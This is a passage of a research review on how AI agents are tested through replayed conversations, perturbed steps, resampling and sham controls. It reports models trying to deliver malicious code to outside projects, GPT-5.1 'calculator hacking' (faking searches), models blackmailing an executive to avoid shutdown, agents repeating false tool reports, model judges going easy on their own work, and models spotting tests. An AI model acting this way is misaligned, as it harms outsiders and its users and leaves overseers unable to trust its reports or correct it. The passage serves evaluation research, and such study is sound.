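rate of attacks = share of runs that reach the state × share of those that attack

An 83% chance of attacking from the point where a replay starts produces 83 attacks per 1,000 runs if one run in ten reaches that point, but fewer than one if only one run in a thousand does. Running more continuations gives a more precise estimate of the chance of attacking, but doesn't show how often runs reach that point.

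The rate from the original test, 9 of 43 runs, applies only to Mythos 5 on those challenges, with internet access, no cyber safeguards and some faulty instructions. To see whether the behaviour was more general, AISI generated 100 simulated scenarios. Each started with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge and gave the agent a chance to attack an outsider. AISI ran each scenario two to five times per model.

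| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
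| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same score but don't warrant the same confidence. GPT-5.5 didn't attempt the attack mostly because it looked difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attempt it. Opus 4.8's score may be too low because the model hit its text limit in 153 of 200 runs.

Models' awareness that they may be in a test complicates this table too. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra said that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The scenarios show that the July attack was not peculiar to one transcript, but AISI built them to tempt the models, so the percentages don't show how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

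### Replaying deployed conversations

A developer can get closer to ordinary use by replaying a large sample of real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had a newer model write the next reply, and checked the replies for misconduct. They found that GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, a habit they called "calculator hacking". They traced it to a training error that had rewarded superficial use of the browser.

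A test designer would probably not have thought of that scenario. Real conversations also give a model less reason to suspect a test. They contain typos, dropped topics and irrelevant details, and most do not obviously tempt the model to misbehave. Invented scenarios tend to build towards a particular choice, and a model can learn to recognise this.

OpenAI has since extended the idea to agents. Its September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Agents are harder to replay than chats because a simulator has to produce tool results for new actions, and the agent may be able to tell that those results are simulated.

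A developer can estimate how often misconduct occurs from a sample of real conversations, but not from a single incident. The sample has to be large if the misconduct is rare. If it happens once in 10,000 replies, a developer needs about 30,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The estimate is also for a slightly wrong population. The new model writes only the last reply, and everything before it comes from a user talking to the old model. If s is the state of a conversation and r(s) is the new model's rate of misconduct in that state, then

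replay rate = Σ p_old(s) × r(s)

deployment rate = Σ p_new(s) × r(s)

Here p_old and p_new are the shares of conversations that reach each state with the old and the new model. Suppose the new model misbehaves in 2% of replies in conversations that have become long struggles with broken code, and in 0.1% of replies otherwise. If 20% of the old model's conversations were such struggles, the replay gives a misbehavior rate of 0.48%. If the new model is better at coding and only 5% of its conversations become struggles, its real rate is about 0.20%, less than half the replay estimate. If the new model instead led users into more difficult situations, the replay would underestimate its rate.

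The inherited text can also change r(s) itself, because models tend to copy habits from it, as Choi and colleagues showed in their swap experiments. An honest model may continue a deception it would never have started, or a deceptive model may behave honestly after inheriting honest text.

A developer can check for some of these distortions. As a sham control, the developer can have the old model rewrite its own last replies. The developer can also replay only the first reply in each conversation, which has no inherited turns before it. If the rate differs in later replies, the inherited turns may be the cause, although later requests may also be harder. After release, the developer can compare the forecast with the new model's behavior.

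None of these checks helps with misconduct that takes many steps. Replaying a single reply could catch Mythos 5 proposing to attack an outside project, but not its later efforts to win over the maintainers after someone had warned them about the code.

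## What a change in behaviour does and does not show

Sham controls and enough runs can show that a perturbation changed an agent's behaviour, but not why. Suppose a tester rewrites the airline agent's message at step 6 in another model's words and changes the quoted price from $67 to $17. If the agent then searches for flights again instead of listing the details for the traveller to confirm, there are at least six possible explanations.

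### Six explanations for one change

| Explanation | Why the agent might search again | Comparison that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | The edit also removed the reasoning in which the agent compared fares | Keep the edit and restore the missing facts in a plain note |
| Copied pattern | The new wording is hesitant, and the agent continues in that manner | Keep the facts and make the wording confident |
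| Obedience to a higher-ranked message | The system prompt tells the agent to recheck prices that don't add up | Move the same instruction to a user message or a tool result |
| Surprise at unfamiliar text | Odd wording makes the agent's next step less predictable | Use another model's wording that the agent finds as probable as its own |
| Suspicion of a test | The agent takes the odd message as a sign of a test and becomes careful | Keep the edit and add or remove other signs of a test |
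| Changed view of what is its own | The agent treats the quote as someone else's and checks it | Keep the words and their position, and change only the stated author |

Several of these can be true at once, so each comparison should change only one thing. Even a simple deletion can change more than that. In *Bridge Evidence*, deleting a document from a search agent's results also leaves the agent with nine results instead of ten and moves every lower result up a place, but the paper attributes any difference in behaviour to the missing document alone. Replacing the deleted document with an irrelevant one would keep the number of results and the positions of the others the same.

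Placebo feedback can help show whether a model is using the information in feedback or copying its earlier attempts. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of tasks when it started afresh on each attempt, but 68.8% when it worked from its earlier attempts, whether the feedback on them was real or a placebo. With uncompressed weights, the model did 1.6 points better with real feedback than with the placebo, but still did best when it started afresh. Most of the loss seems to come from having the failed attempt in context.

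Asking an agent whether it suspects a test can make it suspect one, and its answer can be wrong. Researchers can avoid relying on the agent's account by varying the signs that it is being tested.

### Whether the evidence arrived in time

An agent that repeats a false tool result may have ignored contrary evidence or never seen any. The benchmark *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes the two cases by recording when the evidence reached the agent.

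Suppose the airline agent tries to move the traveller's flight at step 8. The tester blocks the change but lets the tool report success, so the booking stays on 16 May. The agent can discover this by reading the booking again. There are three cases:

- Before: the agent reads the unchanged booking, then tells the traveller whether the flight has moved.
- Late: the agent tells the traveller first and reads the booking afterwards.
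- Absent: the agent never reads the booking again.

A case is "before" if the evidence arrives (at step T_E) before the agent first uses the affected fact (at step T_S), and "late" if it arrives after. Telling the traveller that the flight has moved shows that the agent relied on the fact despite the evidence only in the "before" case.

The evidence must also contradict the specific false result. It has to come from a source at least as authoritative as the source of that result, concern the same booking and request, and be unaffected by the fault. For instance, a shop's list of product options can't show that an order is wrong until the agent knows which product the order is for. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) similarly requires agents to have evidence about the right item before they take a consequential step.

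He and colleagues ran five models on 120 cases from the airline and shop tasks of *τ-bench*, for 1,191 runs with a fault. In every case, the agent had some permitted way to get the evidence in time. Each model attempted only cases it had solved without the fault. The main analysis uses each model's first run on each case, and 141 of these runs involved a blocked booking change. The run counts below are calculated from the published shares for each model.

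| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs that adopted the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Late | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents adopted the false report in 101 of the 141 runs, or 72%. The evidence appeared in 44 of those 101 runs. It came in time in 17 and too late in 27. When the evidence came in time, agents still adopted the report in 17 of 57 runs, or 30%. DeepSeek Flash accounted for 13 or 14 of those 17 runs, so the 30% rate mostly reflects one model.

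DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the false report in all 30 of its runs and never reread the booking, before or after. This shows that it doesn't check, but not how it would respond to contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the booking in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the false report once.

Another fault gives much stronger evidence that agents overlook contradictions. When He and colleagues moved the return date of a round trip earlier, the outbound flight in the same tool result showed that the new date was impossible, but agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. Evidence counts as "timely" here if the text was in the agent's record, whether or not the agent made the connection.

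The agents decided whether to look, so comparing early and late evidence cannot establish causation. A model that rereads a booking may also be more careful in other ways. In a paired test, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the booking back. Runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. This supports the view that timely evidence reduces adoption, though the cue could have affected the agents in other ways too.

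Randomising the evidence itself would be a better test. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) flips a coin at each eligible point in a run, for example to decide whether to review a proposed tool call. After a blocked change, a harness could likewise randomise whether the agent sees the unchanged booking before it replies.

An agent's final position can also mislead readers about its first mistake. Of the 17 runs that adopted the false report despite timely evidence, 14 still endorsed it at the end. Of the 27 runs with late evidence, 26 had dropped it by then. The paper by He and colleagues therefore distinguishes between preventing an error, revising a false belief and repairing its effects. If an agent tells a traveller that the flight has moved and later corrects itself, it has revised its claim, but the traveller may already have cancelled a hotel.

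### What automatic judges miss

Finding these events by hand is slow, so He and colleagues tested seven automatic methods against human verdicts on 120 runs with faults. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of real adoptions it finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right. A language model that read the transcript scored 0.64. When it also received a description of the fault and what would contradict it, it scored 0.82, but it found the exact step of the first mistake in only 49% of cases.

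The better-informed judge often mistook the presence of a fault for reliance on it. Of the 20 runs it judged in which the agent encountered the false result but did not adopt it, the judge wrongly reported adoption in 16. It made the same mistake in only 5 of 32 runs without a fault.

Another method, adapted from a tool for diagnosing failed agents, found 93% of adoptions when the evidence came in time, 90% when it came late and 9% when it never came. At those rates, it would find about 45 of the 101 adoptions above. The share with timely evidence would appear to be 35% instead of 17%, so agents would seem to ignore evidence twice as often as they do.

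Three human reviewers, working separately, agreed almost perfectly on whether the agent had adopted the false result and usually picked the same step, so the definitions don't seem to be the source of the difficulty.

### Hand-written edits and resampled steps

Testers also disagree about how to find the step that mattered. They can rewrite a step by hand, or they can resample, which means returning to the point just before the step and letting the model write new continuations. The two methods can rank the same steps differently by importance.

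*Thought Branches* compared two kinds of inserted sentences in a scenario where an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive will shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers took reasoning that had led to blackmail and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or another reason to pause. Some were hand-written or borrowed from other runs. Others were resampled, meaning that the researchers had the model continue from that point and kept sentences with the intended meaning. Hand-written and borrowed sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while resampled ones reduced it by up to 100% for some intended meanings.

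The researchers think the model ignores or corrects foreign sentences because they don't fit the surrounding reasoning. The text just after the insertions partly supports this. In the blackmail runs, the model ignored 11% of the resampled sentences and 24–28% of the others. But it changed its plan at similar rates (67% and 62–65%, respectively), so the difference in final outcomes must have arisen partly later.

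Selection may also contribute. A tester can write a sentence expressing doubt at any point, but can find one by resampling only where the model has some chance of producing it. The resampled insertions may therefore come from points where the model was already close to changing its behaviour.

The local pattern reversed in maths problems, where models ignored 9% of hand-written sentences and 32% of resampled ones. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

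Another problem with removing a step is that the model may write it again. When the researchers removed each sentence once, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When they kept resampling until the sentence's idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, sentences that made plans seemed more important than the others. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly affected the outcome.

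Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's advantage, which is how much it changes the chance of a given outcome:

advantage = chance after the step − chance just before it

Suppose the airline agent subtracts 122 from 189 in its reasoning and gets 67 in 95% of continuations. It then books correctly in 90% of the runs with the right figure and in none of the runs with a wrong one. Its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% before the subtraction and 90% after a correct one, so the correct step's advantage is 4.5 points. A tester who changes 67 to 17 by hand would see success fall by 90 points, because the booking depends on that figure. The advantage is much smaller than this drop because the agent nearly always subtracts correctly anyway.

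A tester could instead compare the original step only with resampled steps that differ from it. Du and colleagues object that this becomes unreliable when the model nearly always does the same thing. In the example, 100 continuations would contain only about five wrong sums.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) examines the narrower question of how earlier parts of the reasoning affected a particular later part. A step can strongly influence the next sentence without affecting the answer. Even two rules that both rely on resampling can choose different steps. Mahale tested two such rules on the four-step artificial agent described earlier. One picks the last step with a clear effect and the other picks the step with the largest effect, and their choices differed in 52 of 60 runs. The first rule picked the final tool call, where the outcome became fixed, and the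 second usually picked the retrieval that determined what the call would do.

Reading the reasoning is a poor substitute for either kind of experiment. Du and colleagues give two similar sentences in which a model checks its work on a geometry problem. One had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than chance but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped much more with wrong solutions than with right ones.

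### Actual author and stated author

If an agent corrects inserted text more often than its own, the cause may be the text's style or a belief that someone else wrote it. A two-by-two design can separate these two explanations. In a hypothetical test, the record contains a misquoted fare written either by the same model in another run or by a different model, and labelled as either the agent's own or another agent's. The table shows four possible patterns in how often the agent corrects the fare.

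| Actual author | Stated author | Style only | Belief only | Both, independently | Only in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Self | Other | 30% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Other | Self | 50% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Other | Other | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

In the "style only" column, the correction rate depends on who wrote the quote, whatever the label. In the "belief only" column, it depends on the label. In the last two columns, the average effect of each factor is 20 points, so the averages can't tell them apart. The tester also needs the interaction:

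interaction = (other, other − other, self) − (self, other − self, self)

The first word in each pair is the actual author and the second is the stated one. The interaction is (60 − 40) − (40 − 20) = 0 when the two factors act independently, and (60 − 60) − (60 − 20) = −40 points in the last column. In that column, the agent is lenient only when a quote both comes from it and appears under its name, so the leniency can't be divided into a part due to style and a part due to belief.

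Khullar and colleagues found a pattern close to this last one when models rated code. They measured the chance that a model rates a working patch above a failing one. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches when they appeared in a user's message and 0.92 when they appeared in its own earlier turn. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when they appeared in Sonnet's own turn. Comparing the two models changes the judge as well as whether the judge wrote the patches, but across many pairs of models, the leniency also occurred mainly when a model rated its own work.

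How a tester indicates who wrote a text also matters. Written labels had little effect in that study, so a test that varies only the label could miss an effect of putting the text in the model's own turn. Even if placement does change behaviour, that doesn't prove that the model has a belief about who wrote the text, since training may have taught it to treat its own turns differently.

Asking the model what it believes may not settle the matter. In *Represented but misread* (2026), four models judged whether people or AI had written a set of AI-generated messages. Each model attributed at most 16% of them to AI. Two of the models had generated the messages, and one recognised at most 7% of its own, the other at most 14%. The paper argues that a model's answers can fail to reflect information it represents internally, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the information is missing.

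Giving a model a role also makes it unclear what counts as "self". In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B judged authorship while playing characters such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. For the more distinctive characters, its claims of authorship depended on how surprising the text was to the character compared with the model's default assistant persona. A model playing a pirate may therefore claim a passage partly because it doesn't sound like the assistant. If a tester changes both the persona and the author, the model's own earlier words may no longer count as "self", even though the design assumes they do.

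### When nothing changes

An unchanged result can mean that the agent resisted the perturbation, overlooked it or never used the altered information. Suppose a search returns a false fare of $139 and the agent still books at the right price. It may have checked the fare elsewhere, which would show robustness. It may have kept using a price from earlier in the conversation without noticing the new one. Or the traveller may have chosen another flight, so the agent never used the false fare.

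The tester can first check whether any later message or action depended on the altered fact. In 5 of the 96 *SSCBench* runs with a false product option, the agent never used that option, and He and colleagues left these runs out of their comparison of evidence timing. If the agent did use the altered fact, signs that it checked the fact, such as a second search, are evidence of robustness.

A stronger version of the same change can test for inattention. In the replays of the July incident, a direct order usually stopped Mythos 5 where 16 clarifications had not, so general inattention to the summary can't explain why the clarifications failed.

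Resampling can't measure the effect of a step where the model always takes the same action. Every new sample repeats that action, so the measured effect is exactly zero, however important the step is. Mahale calls this "the absence of a measurement" and recommends reporting how often the resampled action differed from the original. The tester can also force a different action.

Changing an important step may also have no measurable effect because other steps contain the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removed individual steps, paraphrased them or replaced them with filler, among other changes. The results of the different edits were highly correlated, apparently because models could often recover the answer from the remaining steps. Testing several kinds of edit therefore doesn't help much if they all leave a second copy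 of the information.

Sometimes the outcome is settled before a step begins. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B moral questions with and without a hint about the answer. At least one step clearly affected the answer in 58% of responses without the hint and 15% of responses with it.

In *Thought Branches*, removing the model's statements about self-preservation hardly changed the rate of blackmail, so those statements probably didn't drive it. But a model could have a self-preservation motive without writing it down, and the researchers don't treat their result as definitive.

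A null result is most useful when it limits how large the effect could be. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* also tested whether adding retrieved experience to the prompt helped small coding models. None of the nine comparisons was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that any effect was no larger than 3.5 points in either direction.

### Where the kinds of evidence agree and clash

In both behavioural and internal experiments, models treat their own text differently from other text, even when they don't say so. Explicit recognition seems largely unrelated to resistance in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, and to uncertainty in those by G. and Lindsey. G. and Lindsey also replaced the assistant's turns in a conversation with another model's, while keeping the reading model and the format fixed. The internal patterns that track surprise and uncertainty then lay in nearly unrelated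 directions. This shows that the model registers a difference, though it could be one of style.

The experiments give conflicting results on how much text a model did not write affects what it does next. Hand-written doubts had little effect on blackmail, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted about 83% of the false claims that Chen and colleagues inserted into its reasoning. Models that inherited another model's history also closely copied that model's search habits.

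The role of the inserted text may explain much of this. To act on an inserted doubt, the model has to abandon a plan that the rest of its reasoning supports, while a false sum gives it a number it needs for the next step. An inherited history repeats the same habit many times. Testers could check this explanation by inserting false sums and doubts of the same length into the same reasoning, with some of each written by hand and some resampled. If the role of the text matters most, hand-written sums should change the outcome more than hand-written doubts. If its origin matters most, hand-written sentences of both kinds should have less effect than resampled ones.
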